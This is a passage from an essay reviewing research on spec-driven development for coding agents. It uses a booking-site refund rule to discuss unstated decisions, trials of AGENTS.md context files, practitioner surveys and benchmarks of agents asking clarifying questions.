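The same month, Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, described generating a working coding agent from a 926-word specification. The specification, itself written by a language model, covers the command-line arguments, how to handle errors and long conversations, and the loop in which an agent receives a task, calls tools, looks at the results and continues. Monperrus gave it to Claude Code with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file", and the resulting program needed no manual edits. He then gave that program the same specification and instruction, and it wrote another agent. He checked both agents by hand and judged that they satisfied the specification.

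Compiler writers celebrate a similar milestone when a compiler first compiles itself. In Monperrus's experiment, the second step mainly tests the first program. The new agent calls a language model to do the programming, so when it reimplemented itself, it showed that its loop could handle a real job. The second step added less to what the first build had shown about the specification.

Monperrus concludes that the specification should be kept and the implementation is disposable. He acknowledges that the 926-word specification describes a simple program, and that smaller or earlier models produced invalid or incorrect code from it. He recommends staying under 1,500 words, and thinks a sentence that names a data structure or a library is probably too low-level. SPEC.md is longer than 1,500 words and contains sentences of that kind.

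He also tells writers to treat any behaviour the document doesn't describe as intentionally undefined. Whatever the model chose for those behaviours counted as correct, which helps to explain why so few words were enough. Symphony has less freedom because it must exchange messages with a task board and with Codex, and a wrong guess about either can stop it working. Few words may also have been enough because developers have published many basic coding agents, and models have presumably learned from a good number of them.

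Drew Breunig had tried something similar in January with whenwords, a library that turns timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago". The library, described in *All You Need is Specs?* (2026), contains no code. Instead, users give an agent about 500 lines of specification and 125 tests, and the agent writes five functions in whatever language they need. Claude managed this in one attempt in every language Breunig tried, including Ruby, Rust and Bash. He would not build on a database made this way, and notes that SQLite has 51,445 tests.

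Five hundred lines is a long specification for five small functions, and it still contained inconsistencies. In *the spec driven development triangle* (2026), Breunig recalls that users sent in corrections, for example where a test contradicted the specification's rule for rounding. By then he described libraries without code as toys because they were unproven. Larger projects he looked at, including a Python interpreter and a C compiler, relied on large existing test suites, so prose was only a small part of the agents' guidance on what to build. Even so, people working on such projects still argued, in threads of twenty comments, about the right way to implement something.

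The longest of these specifications belongs to Attractor, a coding agent from the software company StrongDM. Monperrus puts it at about 34,900 words. The developer Simon Willison noted that Attractor's repository holds three Markdown files and no code. Other developers have built versions in Rust and Go, but the *spec alignment* page for one implementation, AttractorEx, does not describe it as having every feature.

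StrongDM also published *AttractorBench*, a benchmark in which agents build parts of Attractor from scratch. For the first part, which has a specification of about 2,150 lines, StrongDM called a score of 0.3 to 0.4 out of 1 respectable. The tests checked only about 30 percent of that part's requirements, and in February 2026 StrongDM warned against ranking agents by their scores because it had not yet measured how much the scores varied between runs. People write long specifications for difficult programs, so none of this shows that longer specifications work worse.

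### What an author can safely leave out

Hillel Wayne's essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* disputes the slogan that Gonzalez defends. Wayne treats a specification as the set of all programs that satisfy it, whereas code is a single program. Adding detail makes the set smaller. The specification is sufficient once its author would be happy with any program in the set that somebody might build in good faith. If a businessperson asks in one sentence for a tool that converts miles to kilometres and likes whatever Claude makes, that sentence was sufficient, even though it doesn't say whether to count a mile as 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres.

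*Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) distinguishes details that the specification's writer is indifferent to from details that the writer expects the reader to infer. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" will accept many results, while someone who asks for "professional styling" has a narrower range in mind. The writer can safely leave out details of the first kind, but leaving out the second kind risks the reader inferring them wrongly.

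They also prove a version of Gonzalez's claim. Suppose the author has a particular program in mind. Let H be the information, in bits, that it takes to pick out that program from all the possible ones, and let σ be the number of those bits that must get through for the result to be acceptable. If any program will do, σ is 0, and if only the exact program will do, σ equals H. Code spells everything out, so its length is H + R, where R is the redundancy of the programming language. Prose has to carry only σ bits, but English did not evolve for describing programs, and this adds an overhead Δ. Prose therefore needs at least σ + Δ bits, and it can be shorter than code only if

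σ < H + R − Δ.

Beyond that threshold, prose can't be shorter than code, so Gonzalez is right, at least about length, when nearly every detail matters. The theorem doesn't show which side of the threshold real software falls on. Programs contain a lot of boilerplate, so R may be large, and Wagner and colleagues note that if R is at least as large as Δ, prose could be shorter than code even for a complete specification. Length is also an imperfect measure of effort, since many people who can't write code can write a page of English.

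A programmer on the forum Lobsters, replying to Haskell for all, observed that it is often easier to state a property of a system than to implement it. The five words "Return the thousandth prime number" allow only one answer, but the program still has to find it. The instruction can be this short because mathematicians have defined "prime" exactly. "Let two people play chess" can also be short because the rules of chess, including castling and stalemate, are already published. Refund policies have no agreed definition because each company makes up its own.

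When the specification leaves a choice open, the model falls back on its defaults, which can be very consistent. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents on choices between equivalent ways of writing code, such as how to name fields or handle errors, in a repository with no earlier example to copy. For each of six choices, the agents took the same option almost every time. These were matters of style that no user would have noticed, but an author can at least learn defaults this consistent.

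A model's defaults may not match what people want. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice and explaining code, and left half of the requirements out of each prompt. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 70.7 percent for format requirements but only 22.9 percent for conditional ones, such as giving a warning when the weather calls for it. The models were older and were not writing programs. Newer models probably guess better, but a refund policy consists almost entirely of conditional requirements.

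A model's defaults also change between versions. When a newer version replaced an older one, success rates fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share of stated ones. An owner who regenerates a site with a newer model could lose behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

### The open decisions in a refund rule

The booking site's rule, "Customers who cancel a day before the booking get their money back", leaves at least five decisions open:

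- "A day" could mean 24 hours or the previous calendar date (2 options). If a booking starts at 10 on Saturday morning and the customer cancels at 3 on Friday afternoon, only the second reading gives a refund.
- The site could go by the customer's time zone, the venue's or the server's (3 options). At 7:30 on a Friday evening in July in New York, it is already Saturday in London but still Friday on a server set to UTC, the international reference time.
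- "Their money" could include the booking fee or leave it out (2 options).
- "Back" could mean a payment to the customer's card or credit towards another booking (2 options).
- If a customer cancels the same booking twice, perhaps by clicking again when the page is slow, the site could pay once or pay again (2 options).

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 programs that fit the sentence, though some combinations produce the same program. If the site stores each booking as an exact moment, the time zone makes no difference to a 24-hour limit, and the number falls to 32.

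The owner would probably accept only one or two of the 48 possibilities. A competent model has a better than 1 in 48 chance of being right, because it will rule out possibilities that hardly any owner wants, such as paying twice. The sentence also doesn't mention people who cancel a week ahead, but readers understand it to mean "at least a day".

Five open decisions is not many. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) reports 676 unstated decisions in code that language models wrote for 180 small, ambiguous tasks, an average of 3.8 per task. A decision counted if it was missing from the prompt but present in the code, and if an alternative would have fitted the prompt but made the program behave differently. One prompt asked for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model's seven lines of code contained four such decisions, including whether to return the numbers or their positions and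 what to return if no pair exists.

Most of the decisions concerned everyday matters such as bad input, error messages and the form of the result. Only 3 percent of tasks involved a security decision, but Wu considers those the most serious. In his example, a login system protected passwords with MD5, an obsolete method, and testing whether people could log in would not have revealed this.

### Guessing many decisions at once

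Suppose a specification leaves *n* decisions open that the author cares about, and the model makes each one as the author intended with probability *p*. If the guesses are independent, the probability that all of them are right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Twenty decisions is about what five of Wu's tasks would contain. With *n* = 20,

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

A model that guesses each decision right 90 percent of the time therefore delivers the intended program only 12 percent of the time, and on average it gets two decisions wrong. At 99 percent per decision, it delivers the intended program 82 percent of the time. To do so 90 percent of the time, it would need to guess each decision right about 99.5 percent of the time.

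Independence means that guessing one decision correctly does not change the chance of guessing another correctly. This is probably false for real specifications. A model that has learned a typical hotel's refund policy may answer all five questions as that hotel would. Its guesses would then all be right for an owner with a similar business, but several may be wrong together for the owner of a concert hall.

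Without assuming how the guesses are related, the probability that all twenty are right can be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent when *p* is 0.9, and from 80 to 99 percent when *p* is 0.99. The lower limits come from adding up the chances of error. If each of twenty guesses has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is at most 20 percent. The 12 percent figure for *p* = 0.9 therefore depends heavily on the guesses being independent. A model that guesses right 99 percent of the time will get all twenty open decisions right at least four times in five, whether or not its guesses are independent.

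Generating the program again may not correct a bad guess. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents attempted each task five times. When an agent failed every time, its wrong fixes closely resembled one another, which suggests that it kept misreading the task in the same way. Every model failed on the same eight tasks. It is therefore more realistic to treat *p* as the share of decisions on which the model's habits happen to suit the author than as an independent chance of guessing correctly on each run.

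### Choosing what to write down

An author should write down the decisions that the model is unlikely to guess correctly and that would matter if wrong. If the model chooses correctly with probability *p* and a wrong choice causes a loss *c*, leaving the decision to the model causes an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*. A sentence is worth adding when that loss is greater than the effort of writing the sentence and keeping it up to date.

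Choosing the right decisions to specify matters more than writing a lot. Suppose a program depends on twenty decisions, and the model guesses fifteen easy ones correctly with probability 0.99 each and five hard ones with probability 0.6 each. If the guesses are independent, the whole program is as intended 7 percent of the time. Specifying five of the easy decisions leaves the figure at 7 percent, while specifying the five hard ones raises it to 86 percent, provided the model follows the specification.

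Developers don't seem to be very good at telling which requirements they need to state. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that developers already used, and models met 65.2 percent of those without being told. Unnecessary instructions can also hurt performance, which fell by up to 19 percent as prompts listed more requirements. When an automatic method chose which requirements to state, the prompts were 43 percent shorter and were easier for models to follow.

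For the refund rule, the model will almost certainly refund someone who cancels a week early, so the specification can leave that out. The model will probably avoid paying twice, but that mistake could be expensive once customers discover it, and one short sentence prevents it. Whether the model will refund the card or give credit is harder to predict, and customers will care which it does. The time zone matters a good deal to a site that sells rooms abroad, but hardly at all to a village tennis club. To settle all five questions, an owner could write: "A customer who cancels at least 24 hours before the booking starts, by the venue's clock, gets the full price back, fees included, on the card that paid. Cancelling the same booking again pays nothing."

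The longer version has 35 words instead of 12, and anyone who can read the original can read it. Gonzalez is right that the owner had to make the same decisions a programmer would, but the result is still English. It still leaves out what happens when the card has expired or when one person drops out of a group booking. Unless the agent asks about such cases, somebody has to decide when to stop adding detail.

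Models tend to follow decisions that people write down clearly. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) paired each recorded decision with an input that tested it, and the generated code handled that input as recorded in all 210 attempts. Whenever models departed from a decision written as a prose rule, the rule's scope was open to interpretation. "Fees included", for example, is ambiguous if the site charges one fee for booking and another for paying by card.

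Rules specific to one organisation need the most care, because a model is unlikely to follow them unless the specification states them. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved an old system to new code. The agent carried over the rules the old code enforced with explicit checks, but it missed rules that depended on optional parameters and settings in the database, including one that stopped users from deleting certain standard codes.

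How much detail a specification needs also depends on the work. An essay published by O'Reilly recommends more detail for predictable jobs, such as converting data, and for projects in which one agent's output feeds another, since the second agent will build on the first one's misunderstandings. For exploratory work, it recommends stating limits and leaving the outcome open. It also warns that old plans and outdated examples can confuse an agent, which may try to follow them along with the current requirements. The essay offers no measurements, but its advice fits the refund rule, which is predictable and easy to test.

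## Choosing which architecture documents to give the model

A specification describes the change a team wants, but an agent also has to fit that change into an existing system, so many teams give it background documents too. An architecture document describes a system's parts, their interfaces (the calls through which one part uses another) and the reasons for the design. For the booking site, it might explain that a separate payments service issues every refund, name the function the rest of the site calls to request one, and note that the site keeps cancelled bookings because the accountant needs them. Context files such as AGENTS.md often contain a shorter version of this material.

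Architecture documents take time to write, and a team pays for an agent to read them. Whether they are worth it depends on what the agent could work out without them, and people disagree about how that will change as models improve.

### The argument that documents will matter more

Supporters expect specifications and architecture documents to become more important. Their argument goes roughly like this:

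1. Models are making code cheap to produce.
2. Somebody still has to decide what the code should do. Better models don't make this much cheaper, because the decisions depend on facts about the business and its users.
3. Code shows what a team decided, but rarely why.
4. An agent can't infer a reason that nobody recorded. When it lacks one, it makes its own choice and carries on.
5. As agents write more of the code, more of the remaining mistakes will therefore come from missing decisions and reasons, and documents that supply them will become more valuable.

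GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* argues that producing code is easy, but that it is hard to know what code to produce and to verify it. Microsoft (2026) writes that AI "cannot correct ambiguity that was never resolved".

Developers report that agents make decisions the developers have left open. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, interviewed 15 people who use the practice, and one complained that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Another had described only the database to an agent, which then copied the database's structure into the rest of the program because it had no other description of the data.

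Documents become more valuable only if they contain decisions and reasons, and many don't. A list of the folders in a repository, for example, contains neither, and an agent can list the folders itself.

### The argument that they will matter less

Better models also infer more. An agent that can search a repository, read its history and run its tests can find most of what an overview would contain. It can also guess many of the reasons behind the design, because most companies have ordinary reasons. A model with some accounting knowledge might well guess that somebody needs the cancelled bookings.

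An engineer at the consultancy Scott Logic thought Spec Kit's long instructions explained to the model how to do things it could already do. AI companies compete to make their agents better at analysing and planning work, and the engineer doubted that a set of prompts in an open-source project could keep up. The engineer already found one workflow dated after admiring it less than a year earlier. A developer whom Claudino and colleagues interviewed said something similar about putting numbers on requirements: "now the AI figures this out".

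The engineer also drew the opposite conclusion, that a team has less need to settle everything in advance when an agent can build a feature in minutes, because the team can try the feature and throw it away. This works well for anything the team will notice when it tries the feature, but badly for the accountant's records, which nobody will miss until the end of the tax year.

The two arguments are compatible if they are about different content. Agents may need less and less help with what they can discover in the code, while still needing people to supply the rest. The evidence mostly supports this, but trials so far have tested the effect of supplying discoverable information much better than the effect of supplying other information.

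### Trials of context files

If context files give agents information they lack, agents should complete more tasks with the files than without them. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The tasks were bug fixes and feature requests from real Python projects. The researchers took 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark based on popular repositories, and collected 138 from twelve lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files.

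The agents attempted every task both without a context file and with one generated by a model. On the 138 newer tasks, they also used the developers' own context files, which averaged 641 words. An attempt counted as a success if the code passed all the tests.

| Context file | Tasks | Average change in success | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-generated | 300 from popular repositories | −0.5% | 20% |
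| Model-generated | 138 from lesser-known repositories | −2% | 23% |
| Developer-written | 138 from lesser-known repositories | +2.4% | up to 19% |

Chance could easily have produced any of these changes in success, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Having a stronger model write the file did not reliably help. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest leaving generated files out for now.

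The agents followed the instructions in the files, but this didn't lead to more working solutions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests, read more files and did more reasoning, which accounts for the higher cost. Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and found that improving one part of an agent system often doesn't improve the final result.

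Repository overviews didn't help either. Eight of the twelve context files written by developers contained one, as did nearly all the files generated by three of the four models, but agents still took about as many steps to reach a file they needed to change. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps because it searched for and reread context files that were already in its prompt.

The trial shows only that background rarely helps an agent with a well-specified task in Python, a language that models know well. For the 138 newer tasks, the researchers had a model rewrite each description to specify the expected behaviour precisely, and they aimed for tests that any correct solution would pass. The descriptions therefore already contained the decisions that a good specification would supply, and following a project's conventions could do little to improve an agent's test results. A team may still want code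 that follows its conventions, even if the tests would pass without them.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller trial, with 17 tasks from three Python repositories and 288 scored runs, and tried to explain the result. Claude Code and Codex worked without added context, with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a set of wiki pages to consult. Claude Code passed 53 percent of its runs without added context and 56 percent with either AGENTS.md or the wiki. Codex passed 59 percent without added context, 57 percent with AGENTS.md and 53 percent with the wiki.

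Seventeen tasks are too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. By Khatri's own calculation, the trial had a 43 percent chance of missing a true difference of 30 percentage points, and a reliable test for a difference of 10 points would need 120 to 200 tasks. The result is useful mainly because it agrees with the larger trial.

Khatri also examined runs that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one run, the agent built an entire optimisation step for a compiler but made a logic error that no document about the repository would have prevented.

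Two of the other failures fit the explanation less well. One task required a program to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor choice of pattern, but when to renew a token is a decision that somebody could have written down in one sentence. In the other task, the agent knew a rule about which arguments to reject but applied it wrongly, and Khatri describes what was missing as an "exact behavioral specification". So the general context files did not contain what these agents needed, but a better description of the task might have. Khatri leaves open whether task-specific context would help.

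### Why some studies report gains

Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that agents' average time per task fell from 163 to 130 seconds when they had a context file. The agents also produced 20 percent fewer output tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and bill a model's work. Most of the token savings came from a few runs with very high token use, while the time savings were spread across more runs.

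Lulla and colleagues measured efficiency, and an agent can finish sooner without being right more often, so their result doesn't contradict the trials of task success. But it seems to conflict with Gloaguen's finding that context files raise costs by about a fifth.

Khatri suggests that both figures reflect how the text reaches the model, since a larger prompt means more tokens. That could explain an increase but hardly a decrease. He also points out that different agents find different tasks difficult. On six of the 15 tasks that both of his agents attempted, one agent sometimes passed while the other always passed or always failed. A file can change the success rate only on tasks that an agent sometimes passes, so two studies with different agents could reach different conclusions about success. Differences between agents explain less about cost, because Gloaguen's team saw it increase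 with both Codex and Claude Code.

A simpler explanation is that the files contained different instructions. In one of Khatri's repositories, the context file, AGENTS.md, warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards rather than setting out to test it, but it makes sense that a warning about a slow command would shorten attempts and an instruction to test more thoroughly would lengthen them.

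Researchers haven't established which instructions are worth including. Gloaguen and colleagues removed particular categories of content from the generated files and saw no difference in success. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, published in October 2026, still describes the question as unclear.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Repository-Level Generation with Structured Spec-Driven Engineering*, found a much larger effect from a different kind of document. They asked five models to write the main logic of three Python systems. That logic had to call existing data-storage code that the models could not open. Some prompts only described the required behaviour in plain English. Others added a domain model, which describes the system's classes and how they relate, or the signatures of the existing code, which give each function's name and inputs.

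The experiment covered two versions of the storage code for each system, making six cases. With the English description alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed an average of 37 percent of the tests. Adding a domain model raised this to 75 percent, and adding signatures instead raised it to 78 percent. These additions helped because the English description contained all the required behaviour but left the models to guess the function names. Calls to functions that did not exist made up 49 percent of all errors.

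Feng and colleagues also tried replacing the English description with Gherkin, a structured format for example situations and their expected results, hoping it would make the requirements clearer. When the prompt also contained a domain model or signatures, Gherkin did slightly worse than English on average, though it did better in 14 of 30 combinations. The information about the interface mattered much more than the format of the requirements.

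The models in this experiment received one prompt and had no tools. A coding agent working in the same repository could have opened the storage code and read the function names. The result therefore justifies describing interfaces that the agent can't look up, such as those of a payments service in another team's private repository, but not copying every signature into a document.

### How developers use specifications

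Besides context files, developers also write specifications for agents. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Google, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Almost all the files date from 2025 or later, and 92 percent from 2026. The collection includes many abandoned experiments and thousands of repositories from a single app generator, so the researchers concentrated on 266 popular repositories with sustained activity. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development.

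Most toolmakers wanted a specification to describe what to build and a separate design document to describe how, as OpenSpec and Spec Kit both advise. Most other users included the how in the specification anyway. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 documents from the sample, and from its judgments they estimated that 77.6 percent of specifications contain implementation detail. In 58.2 percent, the detail takes up a section or more. Three quarters of the specifications with such detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

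The users added detail for two main reasons. The first was that they didn't trust the agent with some of the work. One team specified the method wherever "AI has very low capability of doing it". The second was that the agent couldn't infer some facts, such as internal interfaces, business rules and team conventions. One participant's design documents included the error codes of the services that the new code would call.

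Some of these reasons will probably last longer than others. Agarwal and colleagues expect that the need to compensate for weak agents may shrink as models improve, but even a better model will need to be given the error codes of a private service. None of the participants mentioned that a specification full of function names and library versions goes out of date sooner, because these change whenever somebody reorganises the code.

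Few people used specifications for everything. Most skipped them for bugs, small changes and one-off scripts, and 82 percent of the specifications in the sample described new features. One participant said that an urgent fix left "no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". Almost nobody used a tool exactly as published. Building one's own tool was the most common theme in the Reddit posts, which suggests that existing tools don't fit many people's work well.

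Agents wrote most of the drafts, and most users read them only partially or asked another agent to review them. The participants who read every specification in full tended to work in organisations where several people reviewed specifications together. In the public repositories, 98.3 percent of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5 percent of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed the documents elsewhere, but the repositories contain little sign of it.

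Most participants said that specifications made agents more reliable, with less debugging, less rework and longer stretches of unsupervised work. They also admitted that models had improved over the same period, and one thought this explained most of the change. A team on Reddit that had used spec-driven development for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". A few organisations saw a different benefit when product managers and developers read the same document. One product owner told a participant, "Now I see what my developers are doing". People who worked alone or only with other developers noticed little of this benefit.

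The practice moved effort from coding to planning. The same Reddit team found that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. One interviewee complained that planning used 80 percent of the tokens. Some toolmakers found a short specification easier to review than code, but several users found the long documents that agents wrote tiring to read. As projects grew, the specifications and the code became too large for people to review or compare.

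Participants who introduced the practice to their teams often met resistance. The person who writes a specification has to do the work up front, while most of the benefit goes to whoever maintains the program later. One participant wanted research to show to customers "because people don't believe experience".

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come less from the agent having a specification than from the developer working out what to build. Several participants said that drafting a specification with an agent had shown them what they hadn't yet decided. One would read the agent's draft and ask, "is that what I want?" If this explanation is right, any habit that makes people think before they delegate should work about as well, including the planning modes in tools such as Claude Code. The explanation would also fit Berry and Wing's idea that good software comes from thinking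 about a problem carefully for a second time.

The researchers propose testing this by having some developers write a specification and give it to the agent, others write one and withhold it, and the rest write none. If the explanation holds, withholding it should make little difference. People who let an agent write the specification and then barely read it should also lose most of the benefit, and the interviews suggest that many people work this way. The explanation is still a hypothesis. The study's participants were interested enough in spec-driven development to volunteer, and its evidence on benefits consists of what they and Reddit users said.

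### Whether the effort pays off

Better evidence would compare the finished software. Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source repositories against a standard for good requirements. Bug fixes made up 11.8 percent of commits (recorded changes) in the top-scoring third of repositories, compared with 20.4 percent in the bottom third. The code in the top third was also about 15 percent less complex for its length.

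Project size, rather than good specifications, may be the cause. The median repository in the top third had 12.5 contributors, and the median in the bottom third had three. Larger projects are likely to have more reviewers and testing, and they may have more people to write documents. The share of bug fixes hardly differed between the middle third, at 20.0 percent, and the bottom third. The top and bottom thirds also had nearly the same number of bugs per thousand lines of code, which is closer to what most people mean by quality. Claudino and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses to test.

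Hill's *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?* (2026) is much larger, covering 88,052 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 119 repositories. It identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the description of the change. Agarwal and colleagues say this makes its results hard to compare with their own. Developers linked issues to their changes long before coding agents existed, so Hill's defect rates can't show whether writing a specification for an agent is worthwhile.

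The engineer at Scott Logic made a more direct comparison, though with only one feature, which was about 1,000 lines of code in a hobby app for go-kart racing. The engineer deleted it and rebuilt it twice, once with Spec Kit and once with short prompts. Both attempts produced about 1,000 lines.

| | Spec Kit | Short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 57 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Review, testing and small fixes | about 5.5 hours | 24 minutes |
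| Lines of Markdown | 4,839 | 0 |

The engineer estimated that working without Spec Kit was about ten times faster. The engineer admitted that two hours spent reading the plan might have been unnecessary, but even without those hours, Spec Kit took about eight times as long. The first version built with Spec Kit also failed to run because the code never loaded a list of race circuits from the database. That mistake was unrelated to the specification, so correcting the specification would not have fixed it.

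Much of the Markdown repeated information the agent could already see. One 406-line file included a justification for using a library of buttons and forms that every other page in the app already used. Another file's description of a piece of code was four times as long as the code.

The feature was an unusually poor candidate for a specification. The engineer had built it before and knew exactly what it should do, so writing a specification could not clarify anything. Nobody else worked on the app, so the engineer could not gain the benefit that some organisations had found in sharing a document. The trial also used a model from 2025. The trial shows that Spec Kit can be very wasteful on a small, familiar feature, which people who use specifications selectively seem to have noticed already.

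Larger projects can have the opposite problem, where the model generates code quickly but most of the work remains. OrangeLoops, a software consultancy, used Spec Kit and Claude Code to generate a working server and a first version of a mobile app from a list of 195 tasks. Generating the code took about two hours, but testing, debugging and reviewing it took four days. The company did not build the same app without a specification, so nobody can tell whether Spec Kit made those four days longer or shorter.

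### What to put in the documents

The evidence so far supports the sceptics' view that documents describing a codebase add little, since agents read code well and an overview mostly repeats what they would find. Documents still seem useful for facts that aren't in the code, although the support for this comes mainly from interviews and from an experiment in which the models couldn't open the files. It also rests on common sense, since a model has no access to information that a company has never written down.

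A useful test is whether a capable new developer could find the fact by spending an hour in the repository. If so, the agent probably can too. If not, the fact deserves a place when getting it wrong would matter. Several kinds of content usually pass:

- **Interfaces the agent can't inspect.** It needs the function names, inputs and error codes of services outside the repository, and what to do when one of them fails. A developer whose system depended on outside services told Claudino and colleagues that specifications should say this explicitly. Another objected that an agent will usually ask, but agents vary in how reliably they do.
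- **Rules of the business.** A model knows how refunds generally work, but not that this company pays them in full when a venue closes because of snow.
- **Unusual conventions and tools.** Agents follow these well once somebody mentions them. Conventions that most Python projects share don't need a mention.
- **Reasons for surprising choices.** Without the reason, an agent may "fix" something that a team did deliberately.
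- **Costly traps**, such as a slow set of tests or a command that changes live data.

Developers' opinions are a less useful guide. When Claudino and colleagues asked their 15 interviewees to rate 40 practices for writing specifications, a majority endorsed each one. People readily agree that specifications should be clearer. But a team that adopted all 40 practices would have a lot to write and read, and each extra rule would take some of the agent's attention away from the others.

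Agarwal and colleagues advise teams to keep conventions and internal interfaces in shared instruction files and to record the reasons for important design choices. A team can check whether a context file helps by running a few typical tasks with and without it. The team should check whether the code follows its conventions as well as whether the tests pass, since the published trials mostly measured test results.

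For the booking site, the context file could be as short as this:

- Request refunds through the payments service, and never contact the card company directly. If the service doesn't answer, mark the refund as pending and try again later.
- Keep cancelled bookings for seven years, because the accountant needs them.
- Run only the tests for the part you changed. The full set takes 40 minutes.

An agent would find nothing about the accountant in the code, and it would probably learn about the slow tests by running them. It can identify the database and the folder layout in seconds, so the owner can leave those out.

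## Finding the gaps before any code is written

People writing a specification can write down only the decisions they notice. The owner of the booking site may never have thought about late-evening cancellations, and an agent will usually fill this gap without comment. If the agent asks first, the owner can decide in a sentence, before any code depends on the answer. Researchers have tested how well agents ask such questions and how much the answers help.

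### Ambiguity, incompleteness and contradiction

A sentence is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading. In the refund rule, "a day" can mean 24 hours or the previous calendar date. A specification is incomplete if it doesn't cover a case. The refund rule is about customers who cancel, so it doesn't cover cancellations by the venue. A specification contradicts itself if two of its statements can't both hold. Suppose another page of the owner's specification includes "Sale bookings are final." Someone who cancels a sale booking a week ahead is then owed a refund under the refund rule but not under this sentence.

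People miss these gaps for different reasons. Readers of an ambiguous sentence tend to settle on one meaning without noticing the other. An omission leaves nothing on the page to notice, and two contradictory sentences can each be clear but appear twenty pages apart. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) notes that a model unable to ask about an ambiguous requirement implicitly picks one reading.

Most recent tests of whether models notice gaps cover only omissions and vague wording. For example, *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took clear programming problems and removed the goal or a technical condition, or replaced an exact term with a vague one. The older benchmark HumanEvalComm also included contradictions, but there is much less evidence about those.

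### How much the answers help

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what an agent gains by questioning a client. They built 100 tasks from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra worked out the requirements from the client's first request and the recorded conversation with the freelancer, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks.

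The agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of starter files. Another model plays the client and has the complete requirements. It answers specific questions, but if the agent asks for everything at once, the client only asks which part to discuss. A third model checks each answer before it reaches the agent. The agent can ask any number of questions, but only before it starts coding.

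Li and colleagues then copy the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, which counts as a success only if it passes every acceptance test for the task. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, and a model grades its answers. There are 512 questions, about five per task. For the booking site, one might ask which cancellations qualify for a refund. The runs have to be separate because a question like that could reveal a rule the agent had missed.

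To measure how much the conversation helped, the researchers gave two inexpensive models the same tasks under three conditions. The table shows the share of tasks each model delivered.

| Model | No client contact | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75 percent with complete requirements and 6 percent with incomplete ones. Asking questions raised its score by 43 percentage points, which closed 62 percent of the 69-point gap. For GLM-5.3 Flash, asking questions closed 34 points of a 66-point gap, or 52 percent.

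The scores without client contact probably understate how well the models guess. The tests call the software in a fixed way, with particular inputs and outputs, and the agent has to learn some of these from the client. An agent that never asks can write sensible software and still fail. Some of the gain from asking questions therefore comes from learning names and formats. Feng and colleagues also found that these matter a great deal when models couldn't open the code they had to call.

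GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested with questions, delivering 67 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 delivered 63 percent, but with 100 tasks the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither model attempted the tasks with complete requirements, so nobody knows how many of GPT-6 Astra's 33 failures better questions would have prevented.

### Missing information and failed implementation

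For the two cheaper models, comparing the three conditions gives a rough estimate of why they failed. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 tasks after asking questions and 25 even with complete requirements, so about half of the 51 failures came from poor implementation and half from missing information. GLM-5.3 Flash failed 61 and 29 tasks in the same two conditions, which gives nearly the same split. These are net figures, since a model may fail a task in one condition and pass it in another partly by luck.

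Agents missed hidden requirements mainly because they didn't ask about them. When they stopped asking questions, the client had fully revealed only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. Misunderstanding the answers was a smaller problem. Agents later described 3 to 6 percent of the fully revealed requirements wrongly and another 2 to 15 percent incompletely.

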